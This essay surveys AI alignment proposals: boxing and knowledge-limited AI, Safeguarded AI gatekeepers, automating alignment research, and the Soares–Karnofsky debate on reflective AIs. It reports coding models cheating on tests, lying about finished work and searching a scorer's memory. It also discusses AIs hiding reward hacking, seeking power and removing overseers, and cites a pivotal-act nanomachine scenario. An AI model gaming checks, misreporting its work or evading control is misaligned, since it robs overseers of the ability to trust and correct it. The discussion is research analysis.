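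However, myopia would not have prevented the trouble with the traffic lights. The AI had no hidden purpose. The city asked for a good controller, and a program that learns about drivers is one. To prevent this, developers would have to apply the same checks to every program the model writes, or refuse requests whose best answer is a program that learns.

Hubinger hopes that either remedy would be easier to enforce without human models, because an AI that models agents such as humans is more likely to become an agent itself. If STEM AI works, he thinks it could do a lot, including work on protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major diseases. It could not do alignment work, because its safety depends on never thinking about people.

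### Stopping at the edge of the familiar

The same overview covers narrow reward modelling, a design that lets the system consider human preferences, but only within one domain chosen by its developers. They train two models together. A reward model learns from human feedback which results people prefer, and an agent learns to produce results that the reward model scores highly. The developers also train the agent to halt in situations too unlike those in its training. People can inspect both models with transparency tools and start again if they find a problem.

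Compared with the other designs, this one barely keeps people out of the system's thinking. The reward model is a human model, though a narrow one, and Hubinger says the design's safety is hard to judge partly because the agent might trick its user. The design does stop the agent from using what it learns about people in other settings. For example, an agent that has learned which bridges reviewers like would halt if it gained access to their email.

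The halting rule is a poor fit for an AI engineer that is supposed to surpass people. An agent trained on bridges with spans of up to two kilometres would halt if asked for a span of three, because that is unlike anything in its training. The developers could loosen the rule to accept the longer span, but this might also let through other unfamiliar situations, since the measure of unfamiliarity may not distinguish a new kind of bridge from a new kind of opportunity. The design suits work in which people can recognise a good result but can't define it, and in which new problems will resemble past ones.

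### Drexler's empty learner

K. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on molecular engineering, proposed to limit what a system knows instead of where it may act. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, begins with a bad situation: AI systems have become able to improve AI systems rapidly, nobody understands how they work inside, and everybody wants to use them anyway. His first step is to have such a system rewrite itself to be as small as possible while keeping its ability to learn:

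Improve(*initial AI*, *initial AI*, metric(*tasks*, min-MDL)) → *distilled AI*

The first argument is the system that does the rewriting, and the second is the system it rewrites. Under the metric, minimum description length (MDL), the best system is the one with the shortest description that can still pass a broad set of tests after suitable teaching. A learner doesn't need to know any Chinese to be able to learn it, so the rewriting removes the vocabulary. It also removes history and the facts of chemistry that depend on quantities like the mass of the electron. The learner can't deduce these facts from logic, so it can get them back only from what people give it.

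People then teach each copy of this learner one specialty, using material they have audited. Drexler calls this "knowledge metering". One of his examples is a specialist that handles the structure, heat and aerodynamics of hypersonic aircraft together. A further round of distillation can remove everything a finished specialist doesn't need for its job, including the ability to learn. The developers can also restart it from the same saved state before each task, so that it never accumulates hints about the world from the problems it receives.

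The method's obvious weakness is that an untrusted system does the rewriting. It could hide a plan in parts that the learner needs. Drexler replies that the distillation would replace such parts with compact ones that do the same job, so nobody would have to understand the old parts to remove them. But the untrusted system would also write the replacements. His better answer is to go back to a saved version from before the system became dangerous. The whole method therefore depends on AI being able to improve AI well before it can scheme against people.

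An appendix applies the method to engineering. A "chat-and-sketch bot" discusses the requirements with users, and a second component turns the result into a formal, essentially physical description of the task. Other components generate designs, test them in simulation and store the good ones in a catalogue. Another translates the outcome into something users can follow. The components that do the engineering never communicate with people.

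Unlike the designs that exclude people altogether, this one can address the question of lifts in a railway station. The bot can take into account that some passengers use wheelchairs and ask the city about them, and the design generators then receive a request for a platform of a certain size that rises twelve metres. The danger of persuasion moves to the bot and the explainer. If their training rewards them for satisfying users, they may learn to present a flawed design attractively, even though the generators have no information about people.

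Drexler acknowledges that it can be extremely hard to judge what a powerful learner could infer from a sample of everyday knowledge. He also warns that safe components can form a dangerous system, because circuit design and strategic planning lie on a continuum of working out how to achieve goals. Current practice still divides the work as he proposed, but doesn't restrict what the components know. Design Conductor, for example, splits its work into similar steps but uses general-purpose language models for all of them.

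Drexler's own view changed too. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, and argues that a system with a narrow task need not have narrow knowledge. His main example is machine translation, where a system may know almost anything about the world and still only translate. The limits are on the job: how long it lasts, how much computing it may use and what side effects count against it. He also welcomes models that predict what people approve of, as a source of common sense for other systems.

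Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He found the limits on such models "flawed, but bounded". He also called the news from language models "far from reassuring" in one respect, because a model that can play many human characters can readily play a dangerous one. Bounded services can do nearly any engineering, including the transit system with its lifts, but without the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

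### Dalrymple's test

David Dalrymple, who later led a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, proposed a stricter form of knowledge metering. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* builds on his proposal, which requires developers to give the training process only inputs that would be just as likely in a world where "octopus minds made of organosilicon" had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early and incorrect theory of the atom. It also requires them to run the training as a fixed mathematical calculation, without a clock, a network connection or random numbers, so that no other information about the real world can get in.

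Bayes' rule shows why the first condition would work. When the AI sees an input, its odds that humans built it change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(input | human builders) / P(input | octopus builders)

If the input is equally likely in both worlds, the fraction is 1 and the AI learns nothing about which world it is in. Anything it learns about humans would then be equally true of the octopuses. Games of Go that a program plays against itself pass the test, because the rules and the program's moves would be the same in either world. Dalrymple also suggested a simulator in which randomly shaped objects obey Newton's laws. This would be more useful to engineers and slightly riskier.

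Inputs that are each almost equally likely in both worlds can still reveal which one the AI is in if there are many of them. Suppose that each training problem is only 1% more likely in our world than in the other, and that the problems are independent. After 1,000 problems, the odds that the AI is in our world have grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. One commenter on the proposal expects even abstract STEM problems to reveal information about our world through their format and range. Even if every input were exactly equally likely in both worlds, the AI could still conclude that somebody had built it, and turn against them.

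*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* claims that all this would reduce performance little, if at all. That may be right about computing speed, but another commenter argues that an AI that knows nothing about people, their technology, their economy or their language can't do many tasks that a better-informed AI can, though it may run just as fast. The commenter's example is making faster computer chips. An AI with that job needs to know in detail how existing chip factories work and which tools are available, and it needs a description in English of what counts as a working processor. A really capable one would also design the new factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The commenter thinks that only "a few extremely narrow slices" of this work would be the same in another universe.

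The table breaks the factory into tasks. A task counts as one that can be stated without mentioning people if someone can write in advance a test of success that a computer could apply without asking anyone.

| Task in building a chip factory | Passes Dalrymple's test? | Can be stated without people? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange a chip's blocks to shorten its wiring | Yes, if the practice circuits are random | Yes |
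| Schedule production steps on shared machines | Yes, if the step times are random | Yes |
| Choose etching gases, temperatures and exposure times | No, it depends on real atoms | Yes |
| Keep dust and vibration below set limits | No | Yes, if the dust that workers shed is given as a number |
| Select production machines | No | Partly: performance yes, promised delivery dates no |
| Choose a site | No | Partly: ground, water and power yes, neighbours no |
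| Protect workers from toxic gases | No | Partly: exposure limits yes, behaviour in an alarm no |
| Obtain permits | No | Partly: written limits yes, officials' discretion no |
| Decide which chips to make | No | No |
| Buy the land | No | No |
| Negotiate with suppliers | No | No |
| Hire and train the staff | No | No |

Somebody else would divide the work differently, but the two columns would still differ. The commenter is right about Dalrymple's test, which only the first two tasks pass. The test excludes the behaviour of real atoms as well as people, and a chip factory mostly controls atoms. Developers who wanted to exclude only people could also keep the etching and the clean room, where much of the technical difficulty lies. They would first have to remove traces of people from the data, because factory records contain operators' notes, and even a table containing only yields may show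 a dip at every change of shift.

The tasks at the bottom of the table are hard to do with these designs because the result depends partly on another person's decision. Buying land, for example, requires the owner to agree to sell. When the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced a factory in Arizona, its press release, reprinted by TechPowerUp, described the plan as depending on a commitment of support from the state and federal governments. A computer could not have checked for that commitment by examining the proposed factory.

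People could do these tasks themselves and leave the rest to the AI, as they do now with engineers who never meet a supplier. But the two kinds of work affect each other. If the permit office lowers the limit for a solvent, the process engineers have to run the optimisation again with the new number. If a supplier is late, they have to rerun it with a different machine. Each time, the AI sees only that a constraint has changed, but from a long series of such changes a clever system would learn that somebody is setting the constraints and what they tend to dislike. Drexler's rule of restarting from a saved state would prevent the AI from adding up these hints, but it would also make the AI forget what it had learned about the factory.

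Team B could also build its factory only as fast as its people could negotiate for it, while Team A could hand the whole project to its AI. The boxing proposal concedes that this "might be a big concern" but still calls for evidence of how much a confined AI can do. *Boxing might work but we won't use it*, a 2023 essay, raises no technical objection to such restrictions but doubts that anyone will adopt them. It was written just after Microsoft and OpenAI had connected what appeared to be GPT-4 to the internet through the search engine Bing. Developers have since gone much further in connecting AI systems to the internet.

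Dalrymple's later programme, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), starts from today's general-purpose models and proposes a "gatekeeper" that controls what an AI may do, whatever it knows. Frontier models help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and state what would count as harm there. Other models search for a proof that a proposed control system keeps the probability of harm below a certain bound, and a separate program checks the proof. Teams of people audit the model of the world before anyone relies on it. This approach allows far more useful work than octopus-neutral inputs do, including work on supply chains and clinical trials, which involve many people. But the proof covers only the harms that somebody has written down, so the gatekeeper can protect a patient on a ventilator at home only if the people who audit the grid model have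 thought of her.

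## Why alignment work brings human interests into the task

Hubinger compared 11 proposals for safe advanced AI. He thinks STEM AI, which must never think about people, is the only one that can't do alignment work. He also warns that a STEM AI could produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build, without making anyone better at aligning it. For example, a chip that does four times as much work for the same power is just as useful to a developer who doesn't know how to align the next model.

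Hubinger sees two ways this might still end well. The owners of a STEM AI might get so far ahead of everyone else that they could put substantial resources into aligning other kinds of AI. They might also use it to develop technologies that could help alignment indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. The emulated people could then do the research, bringing their own values with them. Hubinger finds it unclear whether this is possible or would help. It is also hard to reconcile with a design meant to keep the AI from modeling humans, because although simulating brain tissue is a matter of physics and biology, an AI that tested its simulation would be running an extremely detailed model of a person.

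Either way, somebody other than the STEM AI does the alignment research. That would be unnecessary if most of the research had little to do with people, and some of it does look that way. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* points out that many of the tasks are typical of software and machine learning engineering, such as debugging complex code and securing good training data.

### One project, step by step

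Coding models sometimes cheat on the tests meant to check whether their programs work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. Suppose a company wants an engineering AI to reduce such cheating in the company's coding model. The table splits the project into five steps and shows which of the four kinds of "considering human interests" each step requires of the engineering AI.

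| Step | Human model | Situational awareness | Purpose question | Acting on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the test harness | No, but a model of the AI under test | No | No | No |
| Speed up training | No | No | No | No |
| Define cheating | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judge what the coding model is trying to do | Yes | Almost | No | No |
| Decide what it should do when instructions conflict | Yes | No | Yes, about the coding model's work | Yes, through the coding model |

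The harness is the program that runs the coding model's work and scores it. Building one is ordinary programming, but the builder also has to guess where a clever model might look for the right answer, since o3 once searched a scoring program's memory for it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model what the test is for, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. To avoid such mistakes, the AI has to think about how another mind works, though not a human one. If developers also kept the engineering AI from thinking about agents of any kind, as Garrabrant and Shah thought they probably should, it could not build a good harness.

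Speeding up training requires none of the four. The AI can rewrite the slow parts of the training code and measure the result in seconds. But faster training helps with any model, so this step most clearly advances AI without advancing alignment.

Defining cheating does require a model of what people want. Some cases are clear, such as a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, but others depend on what somebody wanted. Suppose a payroll program has a test that still expects last year's tax rate, and the coding model changes the test. This is a repair if the programmer just wants everyone to receive the right pay, but it is cheating if the programmer has promised an auditor that nobody will touch the tests. The changed line is the same either way, so an AI that examines only the code can't tell whether the change is cheating.

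The company could define cheating itself, as changing test files, reading expected answers or claiming to have finished unfinished work. The AI would then only have to count violations, much as Google's placement agent only had to minimise a formula. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), lists lower rates of reward hacking, the usual name for this kind of cheating, among the alignment goals that a clear number can measure. But somebody must first decide what to count. The figures for Claude and GPT-5.5 measure different things, and a team that reduced attempted cheating to zero could still have a model that lies about being finished.

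Even an exact count can mislead, because a model may stop cheating or may only stop showing it. Carlsmith cites one experiment in which myopic training reduced reward hacking, and another in which training a model against the bad intentions in its written reasoning hid the reward hacking without removing it. To tell these outcomes apart, the engineering AI has to work out what the coding model is trying to do. If the model writes "the user won't check this", the engineering AI needs some idea of what users check to understand it. It also has to know that developers train and test AIs, and that a model may behave differently when it notices a test. To become situationally aware, the engineering AI would only have to realise that these facts also apply to itself.

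The last step is to decide what the coding model should do when instructions conflict. Suppose the payroll company has told the model never to change a test without the accountant's approval. On the night before payday, a manager tells it to make every test pass by morning, because 3,000 people are waiting for their wages. The accountant is asleep, and the test with the old tax rate is still wrong. The model could leave the test alone and delay the wages, change it and tell everyone, or try to wake the accountant. Measurement can't determine which is right, so somebody has to answer the purpose question about the model's work by considering whom the payroll program serves and whose instruction should count.

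The engineering AI could answer this question without asking it about its own work, just as a consultant can write a hospital's code of ethics without wondering whether to have taken the job. The developers could also answer it in advance by ranking the people who give instructions. But a ranking covers only the conflicts that somebody foresaw, and for the rest the coding model needs some sense of whom its work is for. So the coding model has to consider human interests even if the engineering AI never does. Hubinger worried that a STEM AI might create models that think about the world outside its sandbox, and alignment work requires it to create such a model.

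### An engineer or an alignment researcher

Developers who want AI to help make later AI safe can therefore keep the AI on engineering and use what it builds to reduce the danger in some other way, or they can have it do alignment research and accept that it will think about people.

Yudkowsky prefers an AI that does engineering to one that does alignment work. In a conversation in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested having an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. He argued that anyone able to align an AI well enough for that would do better to first use an AI for a "pivotal act", which requires less alignment. By this he means an action drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

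His example was to design self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He said he did not plan to do this and had in mind something easier to align, which he did not name. He called even designing nanomachines "lethally dangerous", though less so than alignment research. If anyone did find an alignment method that worked, he expected about 98% of it to be not thinking about dangerous topics that the task doesn't need. The other 2% would be thinking about one dangerous topic without coming up with a plan that kills people.

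Carlsmith quotes a list of topics that Yudkowsky thinks an AI alignment researcher would have to understand, including AI design, human psychology, game theory, computer security and the ways AI can fail. As an alternative, Yudkowsky described an AI that searches for proteins that would make adults more intelligent, so that smarter people could solve the alignment problem. That AI would need to understand only biology, although Yudkowsky thought this project would probably kill everyone too.

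One commenter on the 2021 conversation defended the idea of using an AI to do alignment research. Yudkowsky thinks that people can usefully work on alignment but can't usefully attempt a pivotal act directly. The commenter inferred that human-level ability is enough for useful alignment research but not for world-changing engineering. There should then be some range of ability in which an AI does alignment research better than people but still couldn't carry out a pivotal act. Developers might be able to make an AI in that range safe by methods that would fail on a stronger one. The commenter conceded that the range may be so narrow that AI passes through it very quickly.

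Yudkowsky and the commenter could both be right, because Yudkowsky compared what the two systems must think about, while the commenter compared how capable they must be. If they are, developers would be choosing between a very capable system that knows little about people and a less capable one that knows a great deal about them. The argument for the engineering AI assumes that knowledge of people adds more danger than the extra ability does. That is plausible if the main danger is manipulation, but less so if the system can design self-replicating machines, which could kill people without anyone being deceived.

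Another commenter suggested a more modest option, a narrow AI that proves theorems for human alignment researchers. Researchers tend to avoid approaches that depend on statements that look hard to prove. If they could give those statements to a very strong prover, they could explore ideas they now dismiss early. This was speculation in 2021. AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but the systems that do this are largely general models that also contain a lot of knowledge about people.

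A theorem-proving AI would never have to consider whose interests its theorem serves, but someone would still have to state the theorem. Carlsmith thinks much of the contribution of formal alignment work is supposed to come from formalisation, the translation of an intuitive idea into precise mathematics. No proof can show that the translation is faithful. For example, a prover might establish that a coding model never writes to certain files without settling whether writing to those files is what anyone meant by cheating.

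Carlsmith favours using AI for alignment research. He agrees that it involves more dangerous topics than narrower sciences do, and counts this in favour of plans that use AI only for the narrower work. But pretraining has already exposed frontier models to psychology, game theory and computer security, so developers who refuse to use them for alignment research would get only part of the safety they hoped for. To get the rest, they would have to train models in a substantially different way. He also thinks the narrower plans generally require the world to hold back AI development for a long time while they take effect, and he doubts that it will. He therefore considers the added risk of using AI for alignment research worth taking.

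### Work that people cannot grade

Anyone who takes Carlsmith's side has to say how people would check the research. He sorts research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measured quantity improved. In "normal science", they can use experiments, predictions and mathematics, which people have a good record of judging. In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue about the answer, as in philosophy, and disagreements often persist. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

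These categories don't match the division between work that concerns people and work that doesn't. Deciding how to formalise reasoning about unproved mathematical statements is conceptual research, but it doesn't involve anyone's interests. The rate at which a model cheats can be measured, but the definition of cheating depends on what users want. An engineering AI might therefore be able to work on some of the alignment questions that are hardest to check, but need help to complete some measurable projects.

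Carlsmith wants to automate the experimental research first and then use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the model to reproduce them. If a method of supervision works in this test, it might also work on questions nobody can answer yet. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where people agree less about the right answers.

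A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a reason to expect that alignment will always be harder to check than progress in AI's abilities. Developers can ultimately measure that progress by the revenue from AI, or later by the world's output of chips and electricity, but they can assess alignment only by human judgement, which may be faulty. I think this follows from what alignment is, because a developer can measure how often a model obeys a written rule, but somebody has to judge whether the rule is good for people.

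In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), AI safety researcher Josh Clymer proposes a way to get good research on questions that people can't grade. People would reward an AI for how it forms its beliefs, including whether it changes its mind when the evidence changes and identifies what is still uncertain. Graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as "How will student loan policies affect university enrollment?" They would avoid questions like "should guns be legalized?" because they might reward the AI for agreeing with them. Developers would train several such AIs under slightly different conditions and ask them to research and debate a hard question together, such as whether to release a new model.

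The AI's conclusions could then be better than its graders' own, because the graders only need to recognise good ways of improving beliefs. Clymer suggests testing this by withholding everything written after 2020 and checking whether the AI rediscovers the main results of the following years. He doesn't claim that the method works by itself. It requires an AI that already does its work more or less in earnest and keeps doing so as the work gets harder. An AI that has instead learned to make its reasoning look good to people could tell politicians what they want to hear about the minimum wage, even though it knows that this is false.

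Clymer's AI is almost the opposite of an engineering AI that knows nothing about people. It may know more about the minimum wage, and about the politicians, than its graders do, and its safety depends on what it does with that knowledge. But ignorance still has a use in his plan. One commenter argued that the AI must not be able to tell whether it is doing original research or repeating work that people know how to evaluate, since otherwise it could behave well only when repeating known work. Developers would have to restrict its knowledge severely to keep it from telling the two apart, and the commenter thought this could cripple it for many kinds of research. They would be trying to limit the AI's knowledge of when people can check its work, which is a form of situational awareness.

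Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI alignment for many years, points out that even an AI working in earnest could make innocent mistakes, and that these may be the more serious problem because they are harder to see. An AI that puts appearing to succeed ahead of succeeding will often reveal this on easy tasks, where people can catch it. Developers might fix that and still have an AI that gives wrong answers to hard alignment questions, with neither they nor the AI noticing. For example, it might sincerely conclude that a coding model should always follow the most recent instruction from someone with authority. That sounds reasonable, but in the payroll case it would let the manager override the accountant.

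Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, reach a similar conclusion about AI researchers that aren't trying to deceive anyone. They are particularly concerned about how people combine many results into one judgement of whether a model is safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs five tests for cheating and that each has a 10% chance of missing a model that cheats. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is

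0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. But suppose all five use the same definition of cheating, and there is a 5% chance that the definition leaves out what this model does. If so, every test misses it, and the chance becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05

or one in 20, which is 5,000 times higher. Adding tests would hardly help. The company would have to compare its definition with what people actually object to, and an AI without a human model couldn't do that for it.

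### What people would still have to ask

Developers could still give a lot of alignment work to a system that never considers what its work is for. It could speed up training, run experiments, count violations of a fixed definition and prove theorems that people had stated. If it were allowed to reason about other AIs, it could also build the test harness. With a model of people, it could even draft a definition of cheating by predicting what users would object to, but it would then no longer have the ignorance of people that was supposed to make it safe.

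People disagree about how much this would speed up the research. One commenter on Clymer's post guessed that AIs able to do week-long machine learning tasks, but without any interesting ideas of their own, could make safety work 5 to 10 times faster if they were cheap and fast enough. Another replied that this would require such tasks to make up more than 90% of the work, and doubted that they do. A standard formula shows why the share matters so much. If *f* is the share of the work that people hand over and *s* is how many times faster the AI does that share, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

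1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If an AI works 20 times faster than a person, handing it 90% of the project speeds the project up about 6.9 times. Handing it half speeds the project up only 1.9 times, and even an infinitely fast AI could no more than double the speed. The sceptical commenter thinks that real alignment requires a person to deeply understand intelligence and agency, which would leave much of the work to people. The more optimistic commenter thinks that ordinary experimental research can reduce the danger considerably without that understanding.

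In the coding project, the slow part includes deciding what counts as cheating, whose instructions take priority and whether the improved model is good enough to release. In making these decisions, the developer's staff would have to consider both users like the payroll company and people like its employees, who never use the model but depend on what it does. They couldn't settle everything at the start, because each time the coding model found a new way to pass a test, somebody would have to decide whether it was a clever solution or a new form of cheating.

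Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make most such judgements early on, when people set the targets and AIs optimise against the metrics they are given. Later, AIs would invent the metrics and increasingly assemble the case that a model is safe, while human researchers would act more like a funding body evaluating the results of a grant. A system that never asks what its work is for fits the early arrangement much better. In the later one, it would choose what to measure without considering whom the measurement is for, and the people reviewing its results would have to consider that themselves before checking whether the numbers had improved.

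## Whether hard research makes a system ask what its work is for

Alignment research makes an AI think about people because they are part of the subject. Soares has another argument, based on how hard the research is. He thinks that an AI working far beyond known methods has to keep asking what it is trying to do and why, and that the answers can change what it is trying to do. This would apply to any subject, even bridge design, if the work were difficult enough.

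Soares raised this question in late 2022, in comments on drafts of a series about AI risk by Holden Karnofsky. They discussed it at length, and Karnofsky wrote up the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Soares reviewed in full. Both had in mind research that advances a field through new insights that challenge existing approaches, not routine help such as code completion.

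They agreed that such an AI would be dangerous if it were powerful enough to disempower people, pursued convergent instrumental subgoals, and did not reliably avoid plainly dangerous acts, such as designing and releasing a bioweapon. Avoiding such acts is a low standard, which an AI could meet without fully sharing human values or accepting shutdown in every conceivable situation. But Karnofsky could not say in simple terms which acts violate it. For example, making a chemical that is both useful and poisonous may be fine in one situation and terrible in another.

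### Four premises

Karnofsky's write-up gives two main premises, each with a lot packed into it. Spelled out, the argument has four:

1. Research that moves a field forward reaches points where no plan, instruction or earlier example says what to do next.
2. An AI gets past these points only with habits that help with almost any goal, such as forming a general picture of the problem, gaining options and removing obstacles.
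3. One of these habits is reflection, and an AI that works out what it "really wants" may arrive at aims that nobody chose for it.
4. Learning to avoid plainly dangerous acts, even in situations as unfamiliar as the research creates, takes much more training than learning these habits.

If all four hold, training will very probably produce an AI that can do the research and pursues instrumental subgoals before it produces one that reliably avoids plainly dangerous acts. Developers who stop training earlier will have a harmless AI that can't do the research.

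### Alice runs out of neurons

To examine the argument, Karnofsky chose a training method that should be among the safest. It starts with a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, with the extra data and computing power that a model of that size needs. He assumes that at some point in pretraining, this model becomes able to stand in for today's best alignment researchers. Developers then use only about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to train it to act exactly as one particular researcher, called Alice, would.

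Alice pursues some instrumental subgoals, as everyone does, but she is very good at not doing terrible things. Soares and Karnofsky agree that a fully faithful imitation of her would be safe. Karnofsky also sees advantages in not pushing the model to outdo people by whatever means work, and in giving overseers few chances to accidentally teach it that dangerous acts are bad only when somebody would notice. If this method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, he would think that developers using more realistic methods might succeed by luck. If the chance were 10% or less, he would think they needed a big advance, such as much better tools for understanding models from the inside.

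Alice studies neural networks by working out what each of their neurons, the small units that do the computing, does. Karnofsky and Soares picture the model that imitates her as a collection of "mini-AIs". Each promotes one pattern and gains influence when that pattern predicts the text correctly. The first useful patterns are shallow, such as that Alice says blue when asked for her favourite colour, or that she starts on another neuron when she finishes with one.

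Suppose Alice has decoded every neuron in the network. Until now she has always moved on to the next neuron, but none are left. Her instructions may include thinking of new insights, but that doesn't help her much. She has to consider what the decoding was for and how the neurons work together, and the model has to predict what she will do.

Soares thinks one of two things will happen. If the model has no pattern for this moment, it works aimlessly. Its version of Alice decodes the first neuron again, picks one in another network, or writes at length about what she has done without getting closer to the next important step. Otherwise, the model has mini-AIs that do what Alice does. They reflect on the goal, look for a position of greater understanding and more options, and remove obstacles.

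The model need not have learned these habits from Alice, because its training text is full of people showing them. They are also useful for almost any goal. When the model goes beyond anything in its training, the same habits may lead it to adopt a strange goal after reflection and then remove any obstacles, possibly including its overseers. Soares adds that developers can't simply turn the habits off, because the model needs them to keep making progress.

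Karnofsky concedes that ordinary pretraining is unlikely to contain moments like these. But it is equally unlikely to teach a model to do first-rate alignment research, and if we assume that it does, we can reasonably assume that such moments came up. One commenter on the *Discussion* rejected this whole account, arguing that GPT-2 should already have persuaded Soares that "big bags of heuristics" can do human-level intellectual work without long-term plans. Another replied that Soares would deny this and would expect any model that could do the research to be dangerous.

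### From changing the plan to changing the goal

A researcher who commented on the exchange gave an example of this kind of reflection. The researcher had spent several weeks trying to prove that a certain distribution must take a specific form, became convinced that it need not, and then asked why the result had seemed worth having and how else to get the same benefit. The researcher guessed that engineers do this too when a promising class of designs turns out not to work.

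Suppose an AI is looking for a lighter cable for a bridge with a three-kilometre span, and no material is strong enough. It asks why it wanted a lighter cable. The cable was meant to make the long span possible, so the AI considers putting a pier in mid-channel. The seabed is too soft for a pier, so it asks why it wanted a bridge. The bridge was meant to get people across the strait, which a tunnel or a ferry would also do. The AI could go on to ask why people should cross at all. It asks the same kind of question each time, and the procedure has no set stopping point. A human engineer stops at the limits of the contract or calls the client.

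Soares thinks it is hard to separate refocusing a research agenda on one's larger goals from revising those goals, and Karnofsky partly agrees. People revise their goals this way when they think through what they have always cared about and decide they only ever cared about part of it. Soares means that the AI develops new concepts and begins to think in qualitatively new ways, as human researchers often do, not that it has to rewrite its own code. He suspects, though, that developers might in practice also let an AI experiment with its code.

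Reflection of this kind need not lead to the purpose question, which includes whom the work should serve. The bridge AI considers the passengers because its brief came from people who wanted to cross the strait. An AI with a different aim would trace its work back to that aim and consider people only as a help or a hindrance to it. If Soares is right, hard research could make an AI ask what its work is for without making it more considerate.

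The researcher who described the failed proof also gave an alignment example, in which developers ask an AI how to make AIs accept correction and it finds that this is impossible in the form they described. An AI that habitually looks for other ways to reach its goals will then look for loopholes, and it is especially likely to find them where its goals differ from the developers'. The researcher still gives the argument much less weight than Soares does. By the researcher's account, Soares thinks progress depends mostly on noticing that one's picture of a problem is wrong and letting it go, whereas the researcher thinks the slow part is finding correct pieces of a new picture among an enormous number of possibilities.

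### Why good conduct might come later

The model will easily learn how Alice behaves in familiar situations, including that she wouldn't murder somebody for money to fund research, even if she could do it undetected. Soares is concerned with situations unlike any in the training text. For example, the AI may have gained enough insight to conquer the world, or it may have revised its thinking many times and be unable to tell whether an early revision was foolish.

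Ordinary text contains far more examples of people pursuing instrumental subgoals than of people refraining from plainly dangerous acts. The examples of restraint are also ambiguous. If Alice secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she still wouldn't murder people for their money, because that would be a bad way to get paperclips. The model could therefore predict her behavior equally well under almost any assumption about her goals, so training never forces it to learn that she is decent.

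An AI with a poor method of gaining options can notice that it isn't gaining any and improve the method, but it gets no such signal if its idea of a dangerous act is slightly wrong. Avoiding dangerous acts also gets in the way of most goals, so an AI that finds a way to follow the letter of a rule but not its spirit will usually be better able to reach its goals.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), a report by MIRI researchers that represents only their own views, describes how this might happen. Suppose an AI is learning to solve puzzles, and its overseers penalise it for hacking the program that checks its solutions. They hope it will learn not to cheat, but it may instead learn the false belief that hacking the checker doesn't work. It would behave the same way until it discovered the truth, as an AI built for research might. In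 another example, an AI that runs a factory gains influence over the employees because this helps production, and comes to value power over people partly for its own sake. Nobody would notice this change until the AI had a chance to gain much more power.

The puzzle solver changes its behaviour because it learns a fact, and the factory manager because its opportunities grow. Neither AI has to reflect on what it wants, so developers who managed to build an engineering AI that never questions its goals would still have to deal with both problems.

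### Karnofsky's replies and a later review

Karnofsky doubts that useful research needs so much reflection. He can imagine an AI that is "dumb in many ways" and not very reflective but does alignment research at any level of quality. He thinks this may be the more important disagreement, because an AI whose reflection doesn't lead it to strange ideas also faces fewer situations in which its good conduct might fail. He has proposed testing this view by seeing whether AIs that still seem silly in many ways can do really useful alignment research.

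Karnofsky also thinks that a realistic amount of training may be enough to teach an AI to avoid plainly dangerous acts, since the AI would not need a correct idea of the best possible future to do so. He suspects that Soares considers it harder for an AI to avoid such acts without having that idea.

One commenter beneath the *Discussion* supported Karnofsky by arguing that few of the best human scientists are crazy, and that few have done much philosophy or self-examination. Another replied that some top scientists are crazy enough that giving them absolute power would be disastrous. A third suggested avoiding the problem, at least for a while, by having AIs apply existing insights on a huge scale, such as by decoding neurons, while people decide what to do with the results.

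Soares puts about 85% on his view. Since the argument fails if any premise fails, he must be at least that confident in each one. If the four premises were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of

0.85^(1/4) ≈ 0.96

Someone who gave each premise an 80% probability would give the whole argument only 41% if the premises were independent. They probably are not, because an AI that needs a lot of reflection is also more likely to reach situations where its good conduct fails, so these figures are only a rough guide. Karnofsky thought someone who had studied the question in much more detail than he had might reach about 70%. He did not hold that view himself, but he came to see the problem as a plausible way for alignment to be very hard even when training looks harmless.

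Soares said his confidence comes from playing a kind of game against himself. One player proposes a way the AI could go wrong after training. The other points to training data that would have corrected that flaw, and the first looks for a subtler one. Soares expects to win this game, but Karnofsky doesn't trust that Soares has thought it through as well as he believes.

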